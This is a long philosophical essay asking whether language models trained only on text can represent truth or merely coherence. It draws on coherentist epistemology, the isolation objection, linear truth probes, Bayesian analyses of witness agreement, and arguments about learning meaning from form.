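# Can a Model Trained Only on Text Represent Truth, or Only Coherence?

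## The isolation objection and why it seems to apply to language models

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Since about 2022, researchers have found that the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence differ in a fairly regular way between true and false sentences. They often call this pattern a representation of truth. That name is open to dispute because a model trained only on text learns only from sentences, and sentences can be consistent with one another and still be false.

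Philosophers who study knowledge call this difficulty the isolation objection. According to the objection, a system of beliefs could be fully coherent and yet cut off from the world, so its coherence would be no reason to think it true. Philosophers raised the objection against coherentism, a theory about human belief, so it needs some restating before it applies to a language model.

### Coherentism, and what it is not a theory of

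Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its fit with the person's other beliefs. "Justified" here means properly held by someone who aims to believe what is true. The theory answers an old puzzle about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates it with Lucy, who believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam. Her reasons are further beliefs, about her earlier results and her preparation, and those need reasons too. The chain of reasons either goes on forever, stops at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs (the foundationalists' answer), or loops back on itself. In a 1985 book that is still the best-known defence of coherentism, the philosopher Laurence BonJour denied that justification runs along a chain. He argued that a whole system of beliefs is justified if it is coherent enough, and that Lucy's belief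 about the exam is justified because it belongs to such a system.

Philosophers have never settled exactly what coherence is. Consistency is not enough. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, "Joan is sitting", "2+2=4" and "tomorrow is Wednesday" do not contradict one another, but none of them supports the others. A. C. Ewing, writing in the 1930s, required each belief to follow logically from all the rest, which is too strict because hardly any set of everyday beliefs would pass. C. I. Lewis required only that each belief be more probable if the others are assumed true. Suppose that John was at the scene of a robbery (A), that he owns the type of gun the robber used (B), and that he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day (C). No two of these entail the third, but P(A | B and C) is greater than P(A), and something similar holds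 for B and for C, so the three cohere by Lewis's test. BonJour counts unexplained anomalies and clusters of belief with few links between them against coherence, but does not explain how to weigh his criteria together. All these tests compare beliefs only with other beliefs, so they can be applied without checking whether John was at the scene.

A coherence theory of truth makes a different and stronger claim, that a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions. The usual objection is that this counts too many propositions as true, since "I am a coffee cup" coheres with "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces". On the rival correspondence theory, truth depends on how the world is, whatever anyone believes or says. Most modern coherentists about justification accept correspondence or take truth for granted, and many treat coherence as a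 sign of truth. In *Coherence as a Test for Truth*, Stern (2004) attributes a further position to the older coherentists F. H. Bradley and Brand Blanshard, that coherence is a test for deciding which of several conflicting reports to accept. Such a test could be a good one even if truth consists in something else. This matters for language models because a pattern of numbers that followed coherence might still pick out true sentences most of the time.

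### The objection and its companion

BonJour himself gave the objection its bluntest wording. If coherence is the sole basis of justification, he wrote in a passage quoted by Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, a system of beliefs could pass as justified even while it was "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe". Spelled out, the argument runs:

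1. If coherentism is right, coherence with a system of beliefs is enough by itself to justify a belief.
2. Coherence consists entirely of relations among beliefs.
3. So a system could be as coherent as one likes while the world had no influence on its content.
4. Where the world has no influence on a system's content, there is no reason to expect the beliefs in it to be true.
5. A belief is justified only if there is some reason to expect it to be true.
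6. So coherence is not enough by itself to justify a belief, and coherentism is wrong.

*Lecture 17* (2025), a handout for a Harvard epistemology course, illustrates the objection with a character called Magic Feldman, who has exactly the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and exactly the experiences of the epistemologist Richard Feldman. If Johnson's beliefs cohere, so do Magic Feldman's. A coherentist therefore has to count Magic Feldman as justified in believing that he is running down a court, even if all he sees and hears is a seminar.

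Coherentists have resisted at nearly every step. Some claim only that coherence is necessary for justification, and so never accepted step 1. Others admit experiences into the system alongside beliefs, so that Magic Feldman's beliefs clash with what he sees, or deny the link between justification and truth in step 5. Lewis's comparison of coherent beliefs to witnesses in court whose stories agree bears on step 4. BonJour replied by requiring that a justified system contain "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which simply arise, as perceptual beliefs do, together with the belief that such beliefs are mostly true. He later gave up this reply. In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) conceded that a system that meets this requirement might contain only a semblance of input. An invented system can include the belief that some of its beliefs come from outside as easily as a real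 one can.

The companion objection is that coherence is too easy to achieve. For any coherent system there are others, equally coherent, that contradict it, and they cannot all be true. Bertrand Russell supplied the standard example in 1907, in a paper he reprinted in *Philosophical Essays*. The example is the sentence "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder", which is false; Candlish and Damnjanovic remark in *The Coherence Theory of Truth* that Stubbs was a highly respectable Anglican divine. Russell saw no evidence that a system of false propositions that included the hanging could not, "as in a good novel", be just as coherent as the truth. His target was a coherence theory of truth, which he attributed to the British idealists, but Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that the idealists held no such theory and that Russell more or less invented it. The example still troubles coherentism about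 justification, though a rival system takes some work to construct. As BonJour noticed, simply negating every sentence of a true system would usually destroy the support the sentences give one another.

Defenders of the coherence theory of truth answer Russell by saying that truth is coherence with what people actually believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* gives this answer for a parallel case, a coherent system in which Jane Austen was hanged, which nobody believes. The answer does not carry over smoothly to a language model, because its training text includes novels as well as what people believe.

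### Training on text, and reading a model's activations

The simplest kind of language model has no input except text. Its developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that fix how it computes, so as to lower the average of

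−log p(actual next token | the tokens before it)

over the whole text. The quantity is zero when the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks towards 0. Take the words "The city of Paris is in", which the training text continues with "France". An adjustment that makes "France" more probable lowers the average. Had the text gone on with "Spain", the same procedure would have made "Spain" more probable. *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (2025) characterises what the model learns in similar terms, as estimated likelihoods of continuations, on the basis of all the continuations in the input texts. No term in the formula refers to Paris. A model that has had this training and nothing further is a base model.

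Between the tokens that go in and the probabilities that come out, the model computes in layers. At each layer and each token position it produces a list of numbers, the activation. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google with 34 layers, each activation has 2,560 numbers, so one can think of it as a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads some property of a sentence off that point. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, used the standard form on Gemma:

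ŷ = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of 2,560 weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for truth, researchers collect statements labelled "true" or "false", record the activation for each, and use an algorithm to find the weights that best reproduce the labels. The weights define a direction in the space, called a "truth direction" only in the sense that shifting an activation along it moves the probe's output from "false" towards "true". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which takes activations from the final token of each statement, omits b, and uses 70% of each dataset for fitting and 30% for testing. Many experiments have studied how well such directions transfer to other kinds of statement.

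Results about probes are often reported as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gets 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a perfectly reversed probe gets 0. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth direction scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in 15 models, with a median of 0.96, on 200 statements that weren't used to fit it. These scores make a probe look slightly better than it is, because they measure only how well it ranks statements. When the threshold was set so that only 1% of false statements passed as true, the median share of true statements that passed was one half.

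A high AUROC also doesn't establish how the direction relates to truth. Lee warns that a direction can predict a label without being the concept the label names, and that the model may not use the direction at all. Lee's own experiment makes this warning relevant here because it tested for coherence. On 85 prompts built from 17 philosophical cases (such as a square circle and the sentence "This sentence is false"), the probe separated coherent from incoherent prompts with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers using only the words or characters reached at most 0.52. The study is small, and every coherent prompt was also a control, so the probe may partly have learned to detect controls. Still, the result gives some reason to think that a linear probe can detect coherence.

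### The objection restated for a model

At first sight Magic Feldman is a fair picture of a text-only model, which has the sentences of people who have seen things and none of the seeing. Goldstein and Levinstein put the worry as a question: if the only inputs to a language model are strings of text, how can it understand prompts about the external world? Translated step by step, the isolation objection becomes:

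1. Training text is the only thing from which a text-only model learns.
2. The training procedure compares the model's predictions with text and never with the world.
3. So the procedure would work as well on a false body of text as on a true one, if the two were equally regular.
4. The actual training text is not tied to the world in any way that such a procedure could pick up.
5. So any state inside the model that seems to separate true statements from false ones follows only relations within the text, such as agreement or coherence among its sentences.

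The philosophers' argument was about justification, but it is far from clear that a language model has beliefs to justify. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the related point that the probabilities a model computes are not probabilities of propositions and do not measure the strength of any belief. The argument as restated for language models assumes less, because it concerns only what an internal state tracks.

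Whether a given model learned from text alone is an empirical question about its training. Most language models in use in 2026 did not, although Williams (2025) could still write in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the inputs, outputs and training data of many language models consist solely of text. Developers now also train most models on images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a proof passes a proof checker. A rating or a failed check can count against a false statement in a way that next-token prediction cannot. Adding images is not enough by itself, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, because a model with pixels for input still needs the right learning history to represent anything more than patterns among pixels.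 The question of whether a model can learn to represent truth from text alone therefore concerns base models trained only on text. Finding a truth direction in a finished assistant cannot settle it, because the ratings or checks might have produced that direction.

The formula shows that training compares predictions only with text. Lee draws the natural conclusion that the model has "no directly inspected world against which a sentence is compared". The claim about false text (step 3) has an empirical side as well as a logical one, since experimenters can write false text, train a model on it and observe the result. A novelist's system may also be less regular than the truth, and so harder to learn.

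The objection depends mostly on step 4, an empirical claim that seems doubtful. Magic Feldman has Johnson's beliefs by stipulation, with no account of how he acquired them, whereas most of the people who wrote that Paris is in France, in the text a model is trained on, wrote it because Paris is in France. It would be surprising if text preserved no information about the world, though how much it preserves and whether a model's words refer to anything are further questions. BonJour's concession is a reason for caution in the other direction, because a corpus is full of sentences that report observations, but so is a realistic novel, and the sentences look much the same in both.

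The comparison with coherentism is imperfect in another respect. Philosophers granted their isolated system perfect coherence for the sake of argument, but internet text, as *Are language models rational?* observes, is nothing like a coherent, unified body. This incoherence might help a model represent truth. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) attributes much of the optimism about language models to the hope that truths form a consistent and inferentially connected whole, so that a model could use those connections to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. Queloz questions whether truths are connected this way in normative domains. If they are for matters of fact, a model could use coherence to find the facts, much as Bradley thought.

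There is evidence that the route is unreliable, at least in what models write. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models choose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and explain their choices. The choices often worked, but the explanations often named the wrong mechanism while remaining just as coherent. He points out that a reader can judge an explanation's coherence from the text alone, but can judge its grounding only by comparing it with the facts. An experiment on a model's explanations does not show what its activations contain.

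### Three things a truth direction could follow

Suppose that a probe on a base model separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The direction it has found might follow the facts, corpus consensus (what most of the relevant training text asserts or implies), or coherence, either with the text just before the statement or with the rest of what the model has learned. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "simple notion of 'truth'" that models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) provides some support for the coherence reading. Surrounding text shifted a sentence's position along such directions, even when that text should have had no bearing on whether the sentence was true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges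 that its truth probes may track coherence or mere likelihood.

Most statements that anyone would think of testing would be classified the same way by truth, by agreement with most text, or by coherence with what else a model has learned. "The city of Paris is in France" is a typical test item. It is true, nearly all text on the subject agrees with it, and it fits with whatever else a model has learned about the Seine and the French government. A direction that tracked any one of these properties would give it a high score.

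Adding more statements of the same sort does not help. Write t for a statement's truth label and c for the label that corpus consensus would give it. If t = c for every statement in the training set, then the weights that best predict t also best predict c, and they will score equally well on both labels in any test set where t = c. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) establishes this for a similar case, in which a probe fitted on examples where the true answer is also the prescribed answer cannot tell the two apart. The choice of training data also matters more generally. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception, and treats the make-up of their training data as the biggest difference among them.

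To tell whether a direction follows the facts or corpus consensus, we need statements on which the two differ. Suppose a model is trained on everything in print up to 1845, and consider the statement "Uranus is the outermost planet". The statement was false even then, because Neptune orbits beyond Uranus, but nearly every astronomy book implied it. It would score high on a direction that followed corpus consensus and low on one that followed the facts.

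It is harder to tell here whether the statement coheres with the text. Astronomers had published tables in which Uranus strayed from its calculated path, and the discrepancies were hard to reconcile with Newton's law of gravitation unless some unseen body was pulling at the planet. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams calculated where that body should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune in 1846. Coherence with the whole of the text, if applied strictly enough, would therefore have counted against the statement. But astronomers could also have explained the discrepancies by supposing that the old observations were bad or that gravity behaved differently at great distances. This is a real case of the many-systems objection, and astronomers needed a telescope to settle which explanation was right.

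The example also limits what "following the facts" can mean for a text-only model. A model trained on a corpus that ended in 1780, before anyone had recognised Uranus as a planet, would have almost no evidence that Saturn was not the outermost planet. A direction in that model could mark "Saturn is the outermost planet" as false only by luck. At most, we can ask that a direction follow the evidence in the text when that evidence conflicts with the majority view.

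An experimenter can separate coherence from the facts by changing the context. For example, the experimenter can precede the Uranus sentence with an invented report that astronomers have searched beyond Uranus and found nothing. The report makes "true" more coherent with the preceding text, but doesn't change Neptune's existence or the contents of the books of 1845. If a direction's score for the sentence rises, the direction has responded to context. If the score stays low with and without the report, the direction followed either the facts or the wider coherence that led Le Verrier to Neptune. Mercury would separate those two possibilities, because it also strayed from its predicted path and the same reasoning led Le Verrier to expect a planet between it and the Sun, but no such planet exists.

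## Agreeing witnesses: when agreement among texts is evidence of truth

The isolation objection succeeds only if the world has no influence on what a system contains, so most replies are attempts to show that it has some. C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses who tell the same story. His reply is the most useful one for language models because a training corpus contains many people's reports, and we can calculate how strongly their agreement supports what they say. BonJour and the American philosopher Donald Davidson looked for the influence elsewhere, but both of their replies have problems.

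### BonJour and Davidson on contact with the world

BonJour's Observation Requirement is that a justified system must contain spontaneous beliefs and treat them as mostly reliable. Those beliefs can then count against the rest of the system. Someone who believes that the cupboard is empty and finds herself seeing a cup in it has to revise something. BonJour used the same idea against rival coherent systems. As Hauptli (2013) explains in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, BonJour required that somebody actually hold the system and that it stay coherent over a long run of new observations. A novelist who had finished a consistent story would struggle to keep it consistent with everything she saw afterwards.

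Hauptli objects that BonJour's reply, as worded, guarantees only "apparent input from the world". This weakness later led BonJour to give up the reply. BonJour also came to see that requiring somebody to hold the system doesn't help. A person can tell that she really has spontaneous beliefs only by being directly aware of her own beliefs, and a coherentist isn't entitled to appeal to that awareness.

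This difficulty concerns what a coherentist may appeal to from inside a system. We can look at a language model from outside and see that it had input. Training text arrives whether or not it fits what the model has already learned, and the parameters change in response. But the input is text, so we still need to know whether the world influenced the text.

Davidson argued that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. In the simplest cases, he held, a belief is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of a bird outside the window causing the belief that there is a bird there. To interpret a stranger's speech, we look for objects that we and the stranger both respond to, and take the stranger's words to be about those. We will then find the stranger mostly right, because if the stranger were wrong about nearly everything, we would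 have no grounds for saying what the stranger's beliefs were about.

John McDowell complained in *Mind and World* (1994) that coherentism, including Davidson's version, leaves thought as "a frictionless spinning in a void". Byrne (1996), in *Spin Control*, reconstructs McDowell's argument against Davidson, which imagines a brain in a vat that receives all its signals from a computer. On Davidson's view, the brain's beliefs are mostly true, but they are about its electronic environment. McDowell thought this would not comfort someone who worries that her thoughts have lost touch with the world, because she learns only that she may be unsure what they are about. Byrne thinks Davidson's view can survive with a small change, which is to deny either that the brain's experience is like ours or that anyone could interpret the brain at all.

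Davidson's argument is awkward to apply to a text-only model because the model resembles the brain in the vat. If the model's states are about their immediate causes, they might be mostly true, but only of text. If they are about more distant causes, such as what the text's writers saw, some of them might be about Paris. Davidson would probably have denied that the model has beliefs, because he thought that having beliefs requires a history of dealing with other speakers and with objects that both can respond to. He denied thoughts even to "Swampman", an exact replica of himself that a lightning strike accidentally makes out of a dead tree, because it lacks such a history. We can't tell from this whether a particular direction in a model's activations separates true sentences from false ones.

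### Lewis's witnesses in numbers

Lewis asked why we believe relatively unreliable witnesses when they independently tell the same story. He answered that a false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories. If the witnesses were not telling the truth, their agreement would be unlikely, like drawing the one white marble from a large lot several times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this passage in its entry on coherentism.

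In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche describes a crime with ten suspects, including Smith, who are all equally likely to be guilty. Suppose each witness names the culprit with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks at random among the other nine. How likely is Smith to be guilty after one, two or three witnesses have named him?

It is easiest to work with odds, the probability that Smith is guilty divided by the probability that he is innocent. They start at 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him with probability 1/2. If someone else is guilty, the witness gets it wrong half the time and then picks Smith one time in nine, which gives 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18. A report against Smith is therefore nine times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. By Bayes's theorem, each independent report multiplies the odds by this ratio:

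odds after n reports = 1/9 × 9ⁿ

Each witness is wrong half the time, so after one report the odds that it is true are 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. A second agreeing report raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 0.9, and a third raises them to 81 to 1, or about 0.99.

Small changes to the story remove this effect. Suppose the witnesses saw nothing and are guessing. Each names Smith with probability 1/10 whether or not he is guilty, so the ratio is 1, and the probability that he is guilty stays at 0.1 however many of them agree. Or suppose the first witness saw something, but the others repeat whatever the first one said. Once the first has named Smith, the others are certain to name him too, so their reports add nothing and the probability of guilt stays at 0.5. Or suppose all the witnesses looked for themselves, but a newspaper had printed Smith's photograph beside its report of the crime, so they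 would name him with probability 0.5 even if he were innocent. The ratio is then 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the probability of guilt stays at 0.1.

| How the witnesses behave | After one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time, errors scattered | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Right one time in five, errors scattered | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| All guessing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second and third copy the first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
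| As likely to name Smith if he is innocent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Agreement is good evidence, then, when each witness has some credibility, the witnesses report independently, and their errors scatter over many wrong answers. The credibility can be quite low. A witness who names the culprit one time in five is usually wrong, but the ratio is still 0.2 ÷ (0.8/9) = 2.25, and six such witnesses against Smith would raise the probability of guilt to about 0.94. This works because the errors are spread over nine innocent suspects. With only two suspects, every mistaken witness names the same innocent person, so a witness who is right half the time provides no evidence.

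### Whether coherence makes truth likelier

BonJour thought Lewis's example proved more than Lewis had claimed. With enough independent witnesses, he wrote, agreement would establish the truth even if no single report had any initial credibility. Lewis had explicitly denied this. Without some initial credibility, he thought, memories that fit together would deserve no more belief than a novel or a daydream. If BonJour was right, coherence could justify believing reports that had no credibility of their own, and the isolation objection would be much weaker.

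On the usual reading of the terms, Lewis was right. Michael Huemer proved it in 1997 for two witnesses, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A. A report has no credibility of its own if P(A | E₁) = P(A). By Bayes's theorem it follows that P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁ | not-A), so the ratio for that report is 1, and likewise for the other. If the witnesses are independent, the ratios multiply. Since 1 × 1 = 1,

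P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A)

and adding more witnesses changes nothing.

Many people find this hard to accept, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if several people with nothing to go on all picked Smith. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* quotes an explanation from Tomoji Shogenji, who assumes that every witness either always lies or always tells the truth. With ten suspects, a witness whose word has no credibility must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Three liars would all name an innocent Smith only once in 729 times. But three witnesses are also 729 times as likely to be all liars as all truth-tellers, so the two factors cancel exactly.

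Huemer has since changed his mind about what the proof establishes. He now thinks it defines both independence and lack of credibility badly. Under his new definitions, agreement among reports that lack credibility can raise the probability that the reports are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he has proved only that this can happen, and that the original definitions are standard elsewhere in philosophy and computer science.

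Roche accepts the proof but denies that it refutes coherentism. He argues that coherentists, who hold that only other beliefs can justify a belief, can still accept that some beliefs are more likely than chance to be true. He adapts an example from BonJour in which Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant without knowing it, believes that the President is in New York. The fact that Norman believes this makes it more probable that the President is there, although nothing else he believes supports it. Roche also thinks that when BonJour wrote of reports with no credibility, he meant reports that leave their claims as likely to be false as true. If so, BonJour was right that agreement can make up for poor witnesses, as it does for witnesses who name the culprit one time in five.

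Norman fits our question better than most of the characters in this debate. His kind of credibility depends on how a belief or sentence came about, so a corpus can be full of credible reports even if a model trained on it has learned nothing about why they are credible.

A separate dispute is whether a more coherent set of beliefs is more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it can be less likely. In their example, a detective believes that a man called Dunnit had a motive for a murder and that several credible witnesses saw him commit it, but also that another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away. She then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Her beliefs now fit together much better, but there are more of them, and the more claims a set contains, the less likely it is that all of them are true.

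Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, answers that the argument uses the wrong probability. The right one is the probability that the claims are true given that reliable sources reported them. Suppose three independent witnesses give reports about Dunnit, a robbery suspect. The first reports that he sped away from the scene, the second that he owns the right type of gun, and the third that he deposited a large sum the next day. The third report makes it more likely that Dunnit did it, which in turn makes the first two claims more likely. Luc Bovens and Olsson proved that in such a case all three claims together can be more probable, given all three reports, than the first two claims were given only the first two reports.

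Still, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets is the more probable. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a result of this kind in 2003, and Olsson proved another in 2005. Both results hold even when the sources are independent and individually credible. A simple case illustrates the problem. On Shogenji's well-known measure, two witnesses who agree on a claim with a prior probability of 0.1 score 10, while two who agree on a claim with a prior probability of 0.5 score only 2. The first pair scores higher because agreement on something unlikely is more striking. But if each report doubles the odds of the claim, the more coherent pair's claim ends up with a probability of 0.31 and the less coherent pair's with 0.8.

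These theorems rule out only a guarantee that the more coherent set of reports is more probable. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, the more coherent set was more probable in most cases, for almost every measure of coherence that philosophers have seriously proposed. So coherence among credible, independent reports seems to be a fallible sign of truth.

### A corpus as a crowd of witnesses

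Text on the internet clearly has some credibility, since people who write that Paris is in France mostly do so because it is. Novels, lies and mistakes reduce that credibility, but for ordinary matters of fact it would take an extraordinary number of them to make a claim as likely to be written when it is false as when it is true. A corpus also contains a great many witnesses. Olsson mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the majority of a large enough group of independent and somewhat reliable voters is almost certain to be right. Where the theorem's conditions hold, the consensus of a corpus is nearly always true.

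A text-only model starts without any information about which sources are reliable, but agreement among them can supply some. Suppose the witnesses against Smith are equally likely to be all partly reliable, meaning each is right half the time, or all guessing. Three partly reliable witnesses would name the same person about 12.7% of the time, and three guessers only 1% of the time. If all three name Smith, the probability that they are partly reliable rises from 0.5 to 0.93, and the probability that he is guilty rises from 0.1 to 0.92. Olsson and Stefan Schubert have argued along these lines that coherence can be a sign of reliable sources, though Schubert later proved that no measure of coherence is a sign of reliability in every case.

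Copying produces agreement even more reliably than honest observation does. We can add a third possibility to the example, equally likely at the start, in which the first witness is right half the time and the other two repeat what the first one said. Copiers always agree, so three reports against Smith now make copying the most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.88. The probability that Smith is guilty drops from 0.92 to 0.55.

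Writers often copy one another, as when newspapers reprint agency reports or websites reproduce encyclopedia articles. If a thousand pages give the same date for a battle and all took it from one chronicle, they count as only one witness. Partial copying weakens the evidence less. Suppose that each later witness repeats the first one half the time and otherwise reports what he saw himself. Each further report against Smith then multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.53, or about 1.42, so about six of these witnesses equal one independent witness. If they copy nine times in ten, it takes about 46. There may well be enough independent observation among the copies on a subject that millions of people have written about, but there may be none on an obscure one.

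A careful reader can sometimes detect copying, because copyists tend to preserve wording and mistakes. Editors of ancient texts work out which manuscripts descend from which by looking for shared errors. This evidence is in the text, so a text-only model could in principle use it too.

Shared error is harder to detect. In the newspaper photograph case, the witnesses are independent and all of them looked, but about half name Smith whether or not he did it. A reader who assumed that their errors scatter would put the probability of his guilt at 0.99 after three reports, and grow more confident with each further one. Widely shared misconceptions are errors of this kind, and experimenters have trained small models on scattered and on systematic errors to measure how much the difference matters. Questions with only two possible answers are especially vulnerable because wrong answers to them cannot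 scatter. Two writers who both wrongly say that a chemical is harmless may easily have made the mistake separately, whereas two who give the same wrong full date of birth for somebody have probably used a common source.

The calculation also describes what an ideal reader could infer, but a language model's training does not directly reward that inference. Suppose a corpus contains a thousand independent reports of the crime, about half of which name Smith, while the rest are spread over the other suspects. An ideal reader would be practically certain that Smith did it. A model predicting the name in the next report would do best by giving "Smith" a probability of 0.5. Inferring that Smith is guilty helps the model only if it improves other predictions, such as those about the trial record or his letters from prison. Whether training encourages a model to represent the truth may therefore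 depend on how much one truth reveals about others.

### When truths are linked to one another

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given this as a reason for optimism about models that learn from flawed data. Queloz quotes him as saying that there is a "relatively simple web of truth out there in the world", whereas lies are disconnected from what is true. Queloz calls truths systematic when they are consistent and connected by inference.

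Where truths are systematic, a reader can fill in what a corpus leaves out. Queloz borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single x in the left-hand square of the middle row. Suppose someone tells us that there is exactly one x, that it is not in the first or third row, and that it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row. We can then work out that it is not in the third column. Geography has much of this redundancy. A corpus that says New York is east of San Francisco need not add that San Francisco is west of New York.

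A reader can also correct errors in a corpus. Queloz imagines a detective whose witnesses have colluded, so their agreement is worthless. But their story has implications, and sooner or later one will probably contradict something the detective has good reason to regard as beyond doubt. The same check can expose shared error. Half the witnesses may name an innocent Smith, but hospital records might put him in an operating theatre at the time, and the hospital staff had no reason to care about the photograph in the newspaper. Systematicity helps here by bringing in evidence from people who were writing about something else and so probably made different mistakes.

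This differs from pure coherentism, because the detective needs something she can trust. Queloz allows for this by suggesting that developers could give authoritative sources extra weight to break ties between equally coherent webs of claims. He also warns that links between claims can spread an error, and illustrates this with a principle from the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. Let P and Q be any two unrelated truths. Since P is true, "P or not-Q" is also true. If someone keeps believing "P or not-Q" but comes to believe, falsely, that P is false, it follows from their beliefs that Q is false too. A sensible reasoner would give up "P or not-Q" along with P, since P was the only reason to accept it. But this requires keeping track of which claims rest on which, and how far a model trained to predict text does so is an open question. Queloz judged in 2025 that models probably made only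 limited and indirect use of the systematicity of truth. He added that what developers train a model to do reveals little about how it learns to do it.

His doubts about normative domains such as ethics and politics rest on the work of value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that there are many distinct values, that they conflict, and that there is no common scale for weighing them. It may be true that you ought to tell a friend what you think of her novel, because honesty matters, and also true that you ought not to, because kindness matters. If two of your beliefs about geography conflict, you have made a mistake, but on the pluralists' view you may find that honesty and kindness conflict without having made one, and you will reasonably feel some regret whichever you choose.

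If the pluralists are right, a model that used coherence to correct its training text would go wrong in these domains by treating one of two true claims as an error. It would also be worse at filling gaps, because the truth about one value would reveal less about the others. But pluralism is controversial. Utilitarians measure every value on a single scale, and Kantians hold that real duties never conflict, so both would expect coherence to work in ethics much as it does in geography.

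## Colours, maps and board positions: how much of the world text carries

The detective who weighs the reports against Smith already knows what "Smith" and "guilty" mean. A text-only model starts without that knowledge, and several linguists and philosophers have argued that it could never get it from text. If they are right, agreement among the witnesses doesn't help the model, because nothing inside it is about Smith and so nothing inside it could be true or false of him.

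### The octopus and the hidden number

The best-known version of this argument is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). It argues that a system trained only on the form of a language (its marks and sounds) has no way to learn meaning (what people use that form to convey). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that has never been on land taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages the small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks as a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and Bender and Koller expect its reply to be useless.

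This was a poor forecast about language models, which now give reasonable advice about bears. The octopus overhears only two people's conversation, whereas a large corpus contains many accounts of bears. But Bender and Koller also gave a cleaner example, in which a learner has read all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but has never seen a program run. They argued that the learner could not work out what the code does from the code alone. They accepted that it could learn something from unit tests, such as a line that sets x to 3 followed by an assertion that x equals 3, because most of these assertions hold.

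In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could get from this leak. Their learner can ask an oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the oracle always answers correctly. The learner must assign each expression a code after asking finitely many questions about it. It succeeds if a second program can tell from the codes alone which expressions are equal in which contexts.

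The learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. To find a code for "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, uses the oracle to compare each with "2+6", and stops at the first one that is equal. The code is that string's position in the order, so every expression equal to 8 gets the same code.

The learner can fail if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages whose programs contain a visible number n and a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The function leq() returns True if n is less than M. Suppose M is infinite, and the learner has asked about values of n up to 1,000. The oracle has always answered that leq() equals True. It would have given the same answers if M were 1,001, but then leq() would be False from n = 1,001 onwards. The learner has to assign the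 same codes in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

Some of this proof's assumptions make learning easier than it would be from real text, and others make it harder. Real text contains falsehoods and answers only the questions its writers happened to address. What "that dog" refers to can depend on where somebody is pointing. Merrill and colleagues expect such complications to make learning harder. But their learner fails if it is wrong about a single expression in a single remote context, and nobody understands English to that standard. Merrill and colleagues also note that if n cannot exceed some maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for a maximum of a million. The difficulty also has little to do with text, since someone who could run the programs and see the output, but could not look up M, would be no better off after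 any finite number of runs. The theorem seems to be mostly about the ordinary problem of generalising from finite evidence.

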